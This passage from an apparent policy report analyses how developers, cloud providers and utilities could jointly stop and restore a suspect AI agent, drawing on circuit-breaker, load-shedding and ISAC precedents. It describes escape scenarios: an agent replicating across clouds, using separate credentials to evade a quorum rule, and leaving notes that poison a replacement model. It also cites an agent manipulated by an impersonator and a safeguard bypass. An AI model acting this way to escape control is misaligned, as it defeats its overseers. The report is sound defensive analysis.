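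Some harm will continue after every copy has stopped. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to find out whether it is still pending. In the accounting case, as soon as the cloud providers had isolated the servers, the firm would need to check the stored card and any orders already placed with it.

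### Who may order what

Any provider can already suspend its own service within the terms of its contracts. The harder problem for a joint protocol is deciding when one party's judgement should oblige others to act.

Giving every party the power to start a joint response does not ensure that anyone will use it, although it would be the fastest rule. Perez describes a man who got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Cloud companies could similarly each assume that the developer or another cloud company was dealing with an agent. Perez raises a related doubt about a South Korean law that lets the head of any central government agency demand the emergency shutdown of an information service to prevent imminent harm to people. He finds it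 hard to see how the law could work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution is dedicated to using it.

Under a single-party rule, any participant's mistake also binds the rest, and an impostor needs to fool only one of them. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. People under pressure can make similar mistakes, so stop requests need to go through the same tested channels as a developer's declaration that it has lost control.

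A quorum rule requires agreement from a set number or kind of parties. It lowers the risk of false alarms but can increase missed alarms and delay. The kind of party matters at least as much as the number. If two cloud providers act on the same alert from a developer, their agreement adds little because both rely on the same evidence. A victim's report and a matching traffic record from a cloud provider are much stronger evidence together. The rule should not give the developer a veto, since the developer has the most to lose if customers hear that one of its agents is out of control.

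An independent coordinator would receive evidence from all the parties, tell each one which accounts to examine, and set the time for joint action. It could see links that no single provider could see, and a small provider would need only one emergency contact. But it would need round-the-clock staff, money, legal protection and strong security, since it would hold sensitive information about many companies' customers. The parties would also need a fallback for when they couldn't reach it.

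These arrangements work best in combination:

| Measure | Who may start it | What it needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving logs | Any party | Nothing for an agreed period, such as 30 days |
| Suspending credentials, or isolating or freezing machines, at one provider | That provider, on its own evidence | Confirmation from a second party within a few hours |
| The same measures at several providers | Two parties with separate evidence, one of which may be a victim | Daily review by the coordinator |
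| Powering down a site | The site operator, or a public authority with the legal power to order it | Regular review by that authority |

This lets a provider act quickly for a short time but makes it hard for one firm to keep a customer offline on its own suspicion. The coordinator would mainly pass on information and set the timing. Providers are more likely to accept that than a private body with power over all their customers. If public authorities need to compel an unwilling provider, legislators will have to give them that power. Perez proposes emergency authority to order interruptions at the infrastructure layer and a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each point where someone can halt it.

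The technical capacity to stop a system should probably come before the rules for voting on a stop, because a quorum's decision has no effect without a working control. Perez analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In cases involving agentic systems where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, not legal authority. Two language models coded the incidents, and judging what someone could have stopped involves some guesswork, so the finding is only suggestive.

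The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sensibly recommends that responsibilities reflect each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. On this principle, a utility should only have to check that a power-off order is genuine and carry it out, without ever having to decide whether an AI system is dangerous. The paper's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and three Chinese telecommunications companies, so some firms that own the relevant equipment have at least taken part in the discussion.

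### What power companies can already do

Separate companies on electricity grids already follow common rules for cutting off customers. The best example is automatic under-frequency load shedding, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires in its reliability standards.

North American grids run at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. If several power stations fail at once, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. If it falls too far, other generators disconnect to protect themselves and the grid may collapse. To prevent this, relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect groups of customers when it falls to a set level, typically within a fraction of a second. NERC's standard requires planners to design these schemes for shortfalls of up to 25% of demand.

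In February 2021, Texas's rules called for utilities to automatically drop at least 5% of demand when grid frequency fell to 59.3 hertz, 15% in total at 58.9 hertz and 25% in total at 58.5 hertz. During a winter storm that month, the frequency fell to about 59.302 hertz, just above the first threshold. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to cut customers manually and kept the automatic scheme from operating. The manual cuts peaked at about 20,000 megawatts.

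The scheme shows that many companies can act together in less than a second without communicating. But it depends on a quantity that every relay can measure and that means the same thing everywhere on the grid, and a suspect AI produces no such quantity. Load shedding also works regardless of which customers are cut off, because any large enough reduction in demand will help, whereas responding to a suspect AI requires finding particular machines.

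Even so, cutting off the wrong customers can do harm. In 2021, Texas utilities cut power to some gas facilities that fuelled power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. Many of these facilities had not registered as critical. A data centre may likewise run software for a hospital or the grid without the utility knowing. Providers would need to list such dependencies before anyone considered powering down a site.

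Texas has since made it easier to target data centres for power cuts. Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which became law in June 2025, sets rules for new customers that need at least 75 megawatts, a threshold that regulators may lower. Utilities must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, to curtail power use by large customers connected after 31 December 2025 when ERCOT orders emergency power cuts. The law exempts certain critical industrial and gas customers. It also provides for a service in which large customers compete to be paid for reducing demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

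SB 6 therefore gives Texas a legal and technical basis for cutting off one large site without blacking out a neighbourhood. A joint protocol could reuse the equipment and the contact lists, but probably not the legal authority, which was written for electricity shortages rather than suspect AIs. The law also lets ERCOT, in some emergencies, have large customers with suitable backup generators either reduce their demand or run the generators. Either response relieves the grid, but running the generators would not stop a suspect AI, because every computer in the building would stay on.

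Neither arrangement was designed for a suspect AI. Both show that cutting power quickly, and even selectively, is technically feasible, but neither helps a utility determine which site to cut or whether the AI has copies elsewhere. They offer a useful precedent for restoration, since utilities reconnect customers as the grid operator allows, rather than each deciding on its own when to do so.

### When service returns

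Restoring service too early can undo the whole response, as OpenAI found in July after it rebuilt Artifactory. But waiting for complete certainty is no answer either. Gruetzemacher notes that people could guarantee success by leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely or by replacing the affected infrastructure, though he doubts anyone would choose this except after an extreme disaster. For an ordinary customer, a much cheaper version would do, in which the cloud company erases the affected machines and reinstalls them from copies made before the incident. The parties could make restoration depend on a few checks:

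- Each participating provider has searched for the known credentials and addresses and reported what it found.
- The customer has replaced every credential that the agent could have used.
- The customer has reviewed unfinished payments, scheduled jobs and changes to records.
- Investigators have copied the evidence they need.
- A named person at each affected provider has approved the restart.

A provider that doesn't reply shouldn't be able to keep the customer offline indefinitely. If one cloud has not replied within, say, 24 hours, the others could restore service on machines they have checked and keep watching for the agent. Work unrelated to the agent should come back first, often within hours. Gulf News advises businesses to agree beforehand on who can stop an activity and who can approve its restart. The customer should provide evidence for the restart but should not have the only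 say, because every hour offline gives it an incentive to underestimate the risk.

Gruetzemacher thinks machines in AI data centres may benefit from a special version of his "safe mode" after a loss of control, but he does not specify what it should include. For the accounting firm, it could mean running its customer software from a clean copy, with new credentials, extra logging and connections only to an approved list of addresses. The agent would stay off. This would let the firm serve its customers while investigators finished their work, and make it harder for a hidden script to contact another copy.

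A related proposal is to replace the suspect model with a weaker one that people have better reason to trust. AI control researchers at Redwood Research and elsewhere distinguish capable models that might deliberately undermine safeguards from weaker models that probably can't. A developer could switch customers to a weaker model while it investigates the stronger one, which would limit the damage to hospitals and other businesses that depend on AI. Anthropic used a form of this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. According to Perez, classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

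A weaker fallback model will fail at some of the tasks customers need, so customers should test it before an emergency. Switching to it also won't help if the fault lies in the harness or in stolen credentials. The suspect agent may have left notes or altered files that the replacement then treats as instructions. The replacement should start from clean files and with fewer permissions, even if it has an excellent record.

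The same release led to the best recent example of staged restoration. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the demonstrated method.

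That case was much simpler than a joint response, because no AI had escaped and only one company had to act. But because the provider lacked a sufficiently selective control, an order aimed at some users cut off all of them for over two weeks. The case also shows why conditions for restoring service should be specific. Engineers who could argue endlessly about whether a model is safe can test whether a classifier blocks a known method. Anthropic disputed the government's evidence and called for a transparent process set out in law. Agreed restoration conditions would not remove such disputes, but they would focus them on definite questions.

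### Exercises so far

There seems to be no public record of an exercise in which an AI developer and several infrastructure providers practised cutting off a suspect AI and then restoring service. The closest examples are two tabletop exercises that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held in 2024. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through an invented emergency without touching real systems. The June exercise, at a Microsoft office in Virginia, included government agencies and companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and a larger one followed in September. Both dealt with security incidents involving AI systems and helped CISA write a guide to voluntary information sharing. They show that developers and cloud companies are willing to rehearse together, but they didn't test how quickly the companies could suspend linked accounts.

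Governments are not much better prepared. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that gaps were particularly evident in emergency response, incident sharing and cross-border exercises. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in a speech that the government would now develop ways to respond to incidents involving agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected (Professional Security, *Minister on AI, comment*, 2026).

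Companies could start with a small drill using a test agent and involving one developer and two cloud providers. They would time it from the opening telephone call until the test customer's ordinary service was running again. Power companies could first rehearse the call and the identity checks without switching anything off. The steps from shutdown to restart deserve as much time as those before them, because that is when the companies would find out whether their backups work and whether anyone on duty has the authority to approve a restart.

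## Stock-market circuit breakers as a precedent

American stock exchanges compete for business, but since 1988 they have had to halt trading at the same time when share prices fall far enough in a day, and they reopen under shared rules. Gruetzemacher and others cite this circuit breaker as a model for AI. It is probably the best-documented case of rival companies halting a service simultaneously. Its history also includes many mistakes. Regulators have changed the thresholds several times, and a similar rule in China lasted four trading days.

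### How the exchanges stop together

The breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies, with its value at the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 15:25 | From 15:25 to the close at 16:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | All exchanges stop for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | All exchanges stop for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
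| 20% (Level 3) | All exchanges stop for the rest of the day | All exchanges stop for the rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each fire only once a day.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains how a halt spreads. Each morning, a shared data service calculates the three index values that would trip the breaker. From 09:30 it receives a new value of the index every second. If the index falls 7%, the service sends a message to every market, and the exchange that lists each share then orders a halt in it. After 15 minutes, the same exchange holds an auction to find a price at which trading can restart. Other exchanges in effect wait for that auction, because they can't trade a share until they receive new limits on its price. Options markets, which trade contracts tied to share prices, have to stop as well.

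Each exchange's rulebook contains the same circuit-breaker rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, approves the wording. An exchange therefore can't stay open during a halt to win business from the others.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which trades S&P 500 futures, is a partial exception. It has a different regulator and does not receive the automatic messages. Its staff instead halt trading by hand when they hear the announcement on a conference call with the other exchanges.

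### Three decades of moving thresholds

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady published its report the following January. According to the MWCB Working Group, the Brady report called the disorder a set of "ad hoc circuit breakers", because trading had broken down where the market ran out of buyers. It argued that coordinated halts designed in advance would be far better than those caused by "chaos and system failure". Much the same argument supports a joint shutdown protocol among AI infrastructure providers.

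Choosing the thresholds proved harder. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made today's rules permanent, describes how the thresholds changed.

| Year | Trigger | Length of halt | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 or 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 or 2 hours | The 1987 crash |
| 1996 | Unchanged | 30 or 60 minutes | Exchanges could handle large orders faster |
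| 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points | Unchanged | Share prices had risen, so the old triggers were too sensitive |
| 1998 | Dow down 10%, 20% or 30% | 30 minutes to the rest of the day | Two halts in October 1997 that the industry thought unjustified |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | The flash crash of 2010 |

The first triggers went out of date because they were set at a fixed number of points. By July 1996, a fall of 250 points was only 4.5% of the Dow. Regulators raised the triggers, but not by enough. On 27 October 1997, the breaker fired for the first time, after the Dow fell 4.54%. The Dow had matched that fall on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed half an hour later, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little evidence that the market had been short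 of buyers. The second trigger was severe and close to the first, which may have encouraged investors to sell as soon as the first halt ended.

A joint protocol could make the same mistake. A trigger such as "an agent has rented 50 machines" might be reasonable when the parties sign and far too sensitive a year later. A trigger set at a multiple of the customer's normal usage would probably stay reasonable for longer, although it would also catch companies that were just growing fast.

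### Four halts in March 2020

The current thresholds went untested until the Covid-19 pandemic, when Level 1 fired four times in eight trading days. The MWCB Working Group gives these times, in New York time, and index movements:

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 09:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12th | 09:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
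| 16th | 09:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18th | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The circuit breakers worked well. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly each time. Every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and everything else within 30 minutes. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts had begun. CME imposed its halts manually, about a minute late, and did not cancel the roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

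Whether the halts calmed the market is much less clear. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges with advisers from trading and investment firms, concluded that they did, and that they caused no harm. The SEC also saw no harm but called the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no trading beforehand to compare with. Prices also tend to swing most in the early morning and then settle, even without a halt.

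*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened just after trading resumed from the same four halts. However, trading volume rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the paper concludes that the halts helped overall. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is more sceptical. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that he saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as the index approached the threshold, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

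The March 2020 halts are therefore good evidence that many competing firms can stop and restart a service together, but they do little to show that stopping helped. That gap matters less for a joint protocol, because a market halt works only if it changes how traders behave afterwards, whereas isolating a server immediately stops an agent from using it.

### Separate pauses in 2010 and 2015

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen when venues act separately. Share prices began to plunge at 14:32, and by 14:45 the Dow was down about 9%. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The Dow recovered within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because the threshold at the time was a 10% fall. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that it should have been.

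Individual venues had their own pauses. CME's software stopped trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds at about 14:45. Prices began to recover at around the same time, though the pause may not have been the cause. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under a rule that did not bind its rivals, so investors could still sell the same shares elsewhere. People in the industry disagreed about whether this made the fall worse.

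Regulators then lowered the market-wide thresholds and brought in a uniform rule for single shares, known as limit up-limit down. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the original version barred trades more than 5% away from a share's price over the previous five minutes for large companies, and more than 10% away for most others. A bigger move led to a five-minute pause on every exchange.

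On 24 August 2015, this rule produced roughly 1,300 halts in single securities, although the S&P 500 fell by less than 6% and the market-wide breaker did not trigger. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. When trading in some of those shares was halted or had not yet opened, traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth. The fund's price could then swing far enough to halt trading in it too. The company that calculates the S&P 500 later began to use prices from all exchanges, which the MWCB Working Group thinks probably made the index more accurate in March 2020.

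Cloud companies could see a similar chain of halts. If one suspends a service that hundreds of other programs rely on, those programs may send repeated requests or restart at a second cloud. Some of this activity could look like the behaviour of a suspect AI to a monitoring system. Each provider should therefore tell the others which suspensions are in force, so they can recognise the side effects.

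Halts can also become much more frequent when everyone is busiest. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that the limit up-limit down mechanism paused over 28% of shares listed on the two main American exchanges in March 2020, compared with 1.4% in January. Providers should therefore staff a joint protocol for more halts than an ordinary month would bring.

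The exchanges have yet to decide whether a large number of single-share pauses should trigger a market-wide halt. The four market-wide halts in March 2020 didn't help them decide, because trading in at most three S&P 500 companies had been paused before each one. Designers of a joint protocol face the same question of whether many small suspensions at different clouds should lead to a larger response. Shared evidence that the suspensions are linked seems a better test than their number.

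### China's four trading days

China introduced its own market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300, its index of 300 large companies, lost 45% in three months the previous summer. A 5% move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index was down 5% at 13:12 on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. Trading resumed after a 15-minute halt, and by 13:33 the index was down 7%. On 7 January, the first halt came at 09:42 and the second at 09:58, so investors had only about a minute to trade between them. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day. The market had lost more than 10% of its value in four trading days.

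Jian and colleagues report no major economic news that week, and suspect that the breaker contributed to the falls. They may understate the other causes, since the Chinese currency was also weakening. But the design had the same flaw as the American rule of 1997. The thresholds were close together and the second closed the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it immediately. The current American thresholds are six percentage points apart, and the second brings only another 15-minute halt.

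### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt sell early so that they won't be stuck with their shares. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, so a rule meant to interrupt a fall can make it steeper. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) set out how this could happen even among rational investors in an early draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, the market closes for the rest of the trading period when the share price S<sub>t</sub> falls to

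S<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α)S<sub>0</sub>,

where S<sub>0</sub> is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, such as 0.07 for 7%. There are two groups of investors, and one is more optimistic about the company than the other. The optimists borrow money to hold extra shares, which is reasonably safe as long as they can sell quickly if prices drop. They can't sell during a halt, so they repay their loans and sell shares as the threshold approaches. At the moment of closure no one is willing to hold shares with borrowed money, and the price has to fall to what the pessimists think the company is worth.

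Suppose the optimists own 90% of the wealth in the market and value a share at $100, while the pessimists own the rest and value it at $90. Without a breaker, the price in the model is about $99. If the market is about to close, the price has to fall to the pessimists' $90. If each group owned half the wealth, the normal price would be about $95 and the drop would be smaller. A breaker can therefore do the most damage when pessimists own little of the wealth.

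In the model, a tighter threshold makes extremely large daily price ranges less common, but it makes medium-sized ones more common and raises volatility on a typical day. However, the model assumes a market with no panic, faulty information or broken systems. It measures the downsides of a halt but leaves out most of the reasons for having one, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The final version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), also tests the model on market data. According to Vereckey, the researchers used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading increased. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold. A big advantage of this method is that it uses every day the market moved towards a halt, not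 only the few days when one occurred.

Jian and colleagues found a narrower effect in China. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold, while the general direction of prices and ordinary volatility changed little. Demand to trade rose without an increase in the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The link between jumps and distance from the threshold was absent in a comparison period before the breaker existed, when the index also made a large move. The result is persuasive but limited, because it rests on four trading days.

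Other studies found no magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 brief halts in single securities on two major European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices neared the threshold, and falling prices partly recovered before the halt. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. It cites the index's 6.07% fall on 11 March, which did not continue to 7%, and the four halt days, when the index passed 7% and settled at various lower levels. This is a weak test, because where the index settled after a halt is little evidence of whether fear of the halt had sped up the fall beforehand.

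The effect may be stronger when traders stand to lose more from being shut out. A European pause of a few minutes in one share is a small inconvenience, whereas China's second threshold kept everyone from trading until the next day. The American futures data don't fit this explanation neatly, because a Level 1 halt lasts only 15 minutes. However, traders may also have feared the later levels.

A joint protocol would have a magnet effect if the customers or AIs it might cut off could anticipate a halt. Customers who heard that their cloud provider was about to suspend many accounts might move their work to a company outside the agreement. A suspect AI might make more copies of itself. Even emailing a warning to the customer could alert the AI, because an agent that maintains a firm's software may also be able to read its email. Providers should therefore give the first warning by telephone.

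### Where the comparison fails

An exchange can use an automatic trigger because everyone accepts the same index value, but that value has to be protected against failures and distortion. Three data centres, in New Jersey, Chicago and London, each calculate the S&P 500 separately, yet the MWCB Working Group still considered the calculation a single point of failure because one company ran all three. It rejected using the price of a fund or futures contract instead, because a single burst of orders can distort it. In December 2020, the price of the largest S&P 500 fund jumped from about $365 to $378 and back to about $367 in less than a second.

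There is no such number for a suspect AI, which also limits the comparison with power grids. Cloud companies can measure a customer's spending or traffic, but a surge in either often has an innocent cause. Chen makes a similar criticism of the market breaker. He thinks regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading and not rely on price alone.

The exchanges also have a regulator that can refuse to approve a rulebook. A joint protocol would be voluntary unless governments required it, and a small cloud company that stayed out might attract customers who disliked the risk of suspension. CME's behaviour is somewhat encouraging. The share exchanges and their advisers had no power over it, but in October 2020 it adopted two of their recommendations. It widened its overnight price limit from 5% to 7%, and it now reopens its main share-index futures five minutes before shares,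 so that investors have a price to go by. However, CME and the exchanges share many customers and had just been through four halts together, while cloud companies and power utilities have much less in common.

A market halt does fairly little harm because investors still own their shares when it ends. But *Study finds circuit breakers help curb wild trading* (Langton, 2020) reports that, in a study by the European markets regulator, halts curbed volatility but sharply widened the gap between buying and selling prices. An online shop that a cloud company suspends for 15 minutes loses orders it may never get back, though ordinary outages often last longer. Its losses would climb quickly if the suspension lasted a day.

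The automatic restart carries over worst to AI shutdowns. Traders can use a 15-minute halt to read the news and reconsider their prices, so the halt may help even if officials do nothing. A suspect AI is no safer after 15 minutes unless somebody has investigated it. If a provider restored the AI's access on a timer, it could resume what it was doing before the shutdown.

Market breakers also have no single opponent trying to defeat them. Traders who sell near the threshold are protecting their own money, and most would be happier if prices rose. Exchanges can therefore publish the exact thresholds, which lets everyone prepare. But if an AI agent knew that a joint response required two cloud providers to find the same credential, it could use a different credential at each. Providers should publish the measures they may take, the time limits and the conditions for restoring service, but keep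 the details of detection private.

*Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, explains that the coordinated American rules apply only during regular trading hours and argues for changing this. In March 2020, S&P 500 futures had already hit CME's overnight limit before three of the four halts. An AI agent can act at any hour, so a joint shutdown protocol that didn't apply at night would fail when the fewest people were watching.

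### What providers can borrow

The exchanges' uniform rules are worth copying, including the rules for reopening. In 2019, while preparing a test, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for opening on the day after a Level 3 halt. They agreed on one procedure before anyone needed it, but they missed another difference. In March 2020, two exchanges would extend a reopening auction if the price moved too far, and Nasdaq would not. Exchange-traded funds without this protection were more likely to pause again soon after reopening, and Nasdaq has since added it. Cloud companies will probably find similar differences in what they mean by "suspend" and "restore". A short shared document could list what each company does when it receives the same message, as CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020) does for the exchanges.

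A pre-set duration is also useful, mainly to protect the customer, as with the limit of a few hours on suspensions based on one provider's evidence. A time limit makes less sense when the evidence is strong, such as when a developer has confirmed that an account is running its stolen weights.

The exchanges rehearse through their shared data service, which runs four tests a year. Each exchange must join at least two of them. Large trading firms must take part in at least one and report any messages they couldn't process. These tests are much cheaper than a full shutdown drill, and AI providers could run similar ones with harmless messages before they practised suspending a real account.

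The exchanges' most valuable practice may be revising their rules after using them. After any market-wide halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis and recommendations. They must also review the rules after a market fall of more than 5%, even if no halt occurred. A joint protocol should likewise require a review after near misses, such as when two cloud providers found a matching credential but no one had complained. Joint shutdowns will be rare if the protocol works well, so near misses would provide most of the evidence for improving it.

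Counting how often each trigger would have fired in the past may be a poor way to set the first thresholds, because customers and agents may change their behaviour once a joint protocol exists, and old records won't show in which direction. Chen and colleagues warn of this problem in markets, where the existence of a breaker changes how people trade. Records from before the breaker existed can make halts look much rarer than they will be, which leads regulators to choose a threshold that is too tight. Providers could run the triggers for several months without acting on them, then for several more with only the mildest measures attached. The second period would be the better guide, because customers would have something to react to.

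## Information-sharing centres as a precedent

Stock exchanges can halt trading together because they all receive the same index value. Banks and power companies have no such shared number during a cyberattack, when one firm may have the attacker's address and another the stolen password. Since 1998 they have built information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) to exchange this kind of evidence. AI infrastructure providers would need a similar way to share evidence in the first half-hour of an incident, but an ISAC has almost no power over what its members do with a warning.

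### How a warning travels

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up a centre to collect and analyse threat reports. The directive described a single centre, but each industry preferred its own. Financial firms opened FS-ISAC in 1999. The electricity industry's centre, now called E-ISAC, is part of NERC, which also sets the rules on load shedding.

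Suppose a bank finds that an intruder has been using a particular internet address. Its analyst submits the address to FS-ISAC, under the bank's name or anonymously. FS-ISAC's staff check the report, remove anything that would identify an anonymous sender, and circulate it. Other banks then search their records for the address and may block it. Much of this exchange is now automated and uses a standard format.

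Each warning has a label showing how widely recipients may share it. Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, which Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) summarises. RED is for named recipients only, AMBER is for an organisation and any of its clients who need to know, GREEN is for a trusted community, and CLEAR is for anyone. The labels have no legal force, and people do break such agreements. Hackaday reports at least two leaks of embargoed software flaws in one week of October 2026. A leak during a joint shutdown could be worse, because the suspect AI might read the warning.

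Membership terms affect who takes part. FS-ISAC charges dues that rise with a firm's size. E-ISAC is free to utilities because NERC funds it from charges on the industry. NERC also enforces reliability standards, so a utility might fear that admitting a weakness to E-ISAC would lead to a fine. To prevent this, a code of conduct bars E-ISAC's staff from telling NERC's enforcement staff what utilities report. A coordinator for AI incidents would need a similar barrier if a regulator ran it.

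ISACs also publish alert levels. FS-ISAC has four, and it raised its level from "elevated" to "high" in September 2012, when attackers were flooding the websites of American banks with traffic. FS-ISAC was warning members to be more careful, but each bank decided what to do about its own website. NERC's alerts have three levels, from advice to "essential actions", and utilities must tell NERC how they have responded to the upper two. Even so, an alert doesn't have the force of a reliability standard.

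FS-ISAC has a playbook for serious crises that sets out who joins the emergency calls and how the industry communicates with government. E-ISAC runs GridEx, a large exercise held every two years in which utilities rehearse their response to attacks on the grid. The financial industry has also agreed in advance on one way to restore service. Through Sheltered Harbor, an FS-ISAC subsidiary, banks save customers' account data every night in a common format, so that another bank could give customers access to their money if their own bank's systems failed. Cloud companies could likewise agree on a common format for the clean copies they would need after a shutdown.

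### Evidence on performance

Good measurements of ISACs are scarce, partly because members share information in confidence. Most public audits cover government programmes that work alongside ISACs, so they provide only indirect evidence about ISACs.

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 56 private-sector representatives from critical industries. Of these, 98% expected the government to give them timely and usable information about cyber threats, but only 27% said it did so to a great or moderate extent. The survey is old and small, but later audits describe similar complaints about slow, vague or over-classified warnings.

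Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security opened in 2016, was supposed to fix the delay by sending attackers' addresses and similar clues automatically between computers. The technology worked, but few companies contributed. In June 2018 Nextgov reported that about 190 non-federal organisations had signed up to receive data, but only six were sending any. According to the department's inspector general, the number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The volume of clues fell by 93% over the same period, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. A joint protocol that depended mainly on one developer's alerts would be similarly vulnerable if that developer stopped sending them.

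This flow is one-way because a company benefits at once from receiving a warning, while sending one takes staff time, means admitting a problem and mostly helps competitors. Rules can correct some of this. NERC's standards require utilities to report certain cyber incidents to E-ISAC and the government within an hour, but the hour starts only when the utility has determined that the incident qualifies, which could take days.

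Faster and larger exchanges do not always tell members anything new. *Helping Hands*, a 2022 study by Xander Bouwman and colleagues, examined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published a list of malicious websites. The list mostly repeated what commercial sources already had. To avoid blocking innocent sites, the coalition required several existing security tools to flag a site before listing it, which excluded many of its members' own discoveries. The coalition was most useful on new threats, although its checks tended to filter these out. When pandemic-related sites were listed, existing tools had recognised only 25% of them, compared with 58% of all listed sites.

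Evidence about a suspect AI will usually be new, since no security company will have seen that credential before. A coordinator that insisted on outside confirmation before passing anything on would hold back the most valuable warnings. It would do better to circulate unconfirmed addresses quickly, labelled as such, and require demanding checks only for suspensions.

Funding is also a problem. The ISAC for state and local governments relied on federal funding until the end of September 2025, when the government withdrew it and the centre turned to paid membership. A coordinator that must be available at all hours needs more dependable funding.

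### Free to ignore it

An ISAC circulates a warning and lets each member decide whether and when to act, whereas a joint protocol obliges or authorises specific members to take specific actions by a set time.

In the case of the accounting firm's agent, Northcloud could have posted the suspect server's contacts to an ISAC for cloud companies that morning. Southcloud would have received them along with that day's other warnings, and someone might have searched for them that afternoon. If Southcloud had found the matching account, it could have closed it at once without knowing that Northcloud's copy of the agent was still running and ready to replace it. The agent would then have survived even though both companies had acted responsibly.

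Letting each ISAC member decide how to respond to a warning has advantages. A mistaken warning does little harm if each recipient checks it against its own records before acting. A company can also join without giving up control over its dealings with customers, which probably explains why direct competitors have belonged to the same ISACs for more than 25 years. Few would have joined a body that could order them to disconnect a customer.

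A duty to search for an attacker's addresses lies between the two. Such a duty might have alerted OpenAI sooner in July. Members would have to report within a set time whether they had found an address, but each could still decide whether to suspend the account. It would be easy to spot a member that failed to report in time.

Anonymity needs more care here than in an ordinary ISAC. An anonymous warning is enough to justify a search, but a quorum rule that requires separate evidence from two parties fails if one company can submit the same suspicion twice. The coordinator should therefore know who sent each report, even if it hides the name from other members.

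### The bodies that exist for AI

Several organisations now share information about AI risks or plan to, but none was set up to stop a suspect AI.

| Body | State in early December 2026 | Cloud companies | Power companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In use since March 2025 | Amazon and Microsoft; Google takes part through Google DeepMind | None |
| AI-ISAC | Planned, with no public sign of a launch | Undecided | Undecided |
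| Gold Eagle | Running since July 2026 | Not disclosed | Expected to use it, but none named |
| SAFE | Published as a draft in August 2026 | Invited; Amazon and Microsoft contribute to the alliance behind it | Invited, but none named in the main announcements |

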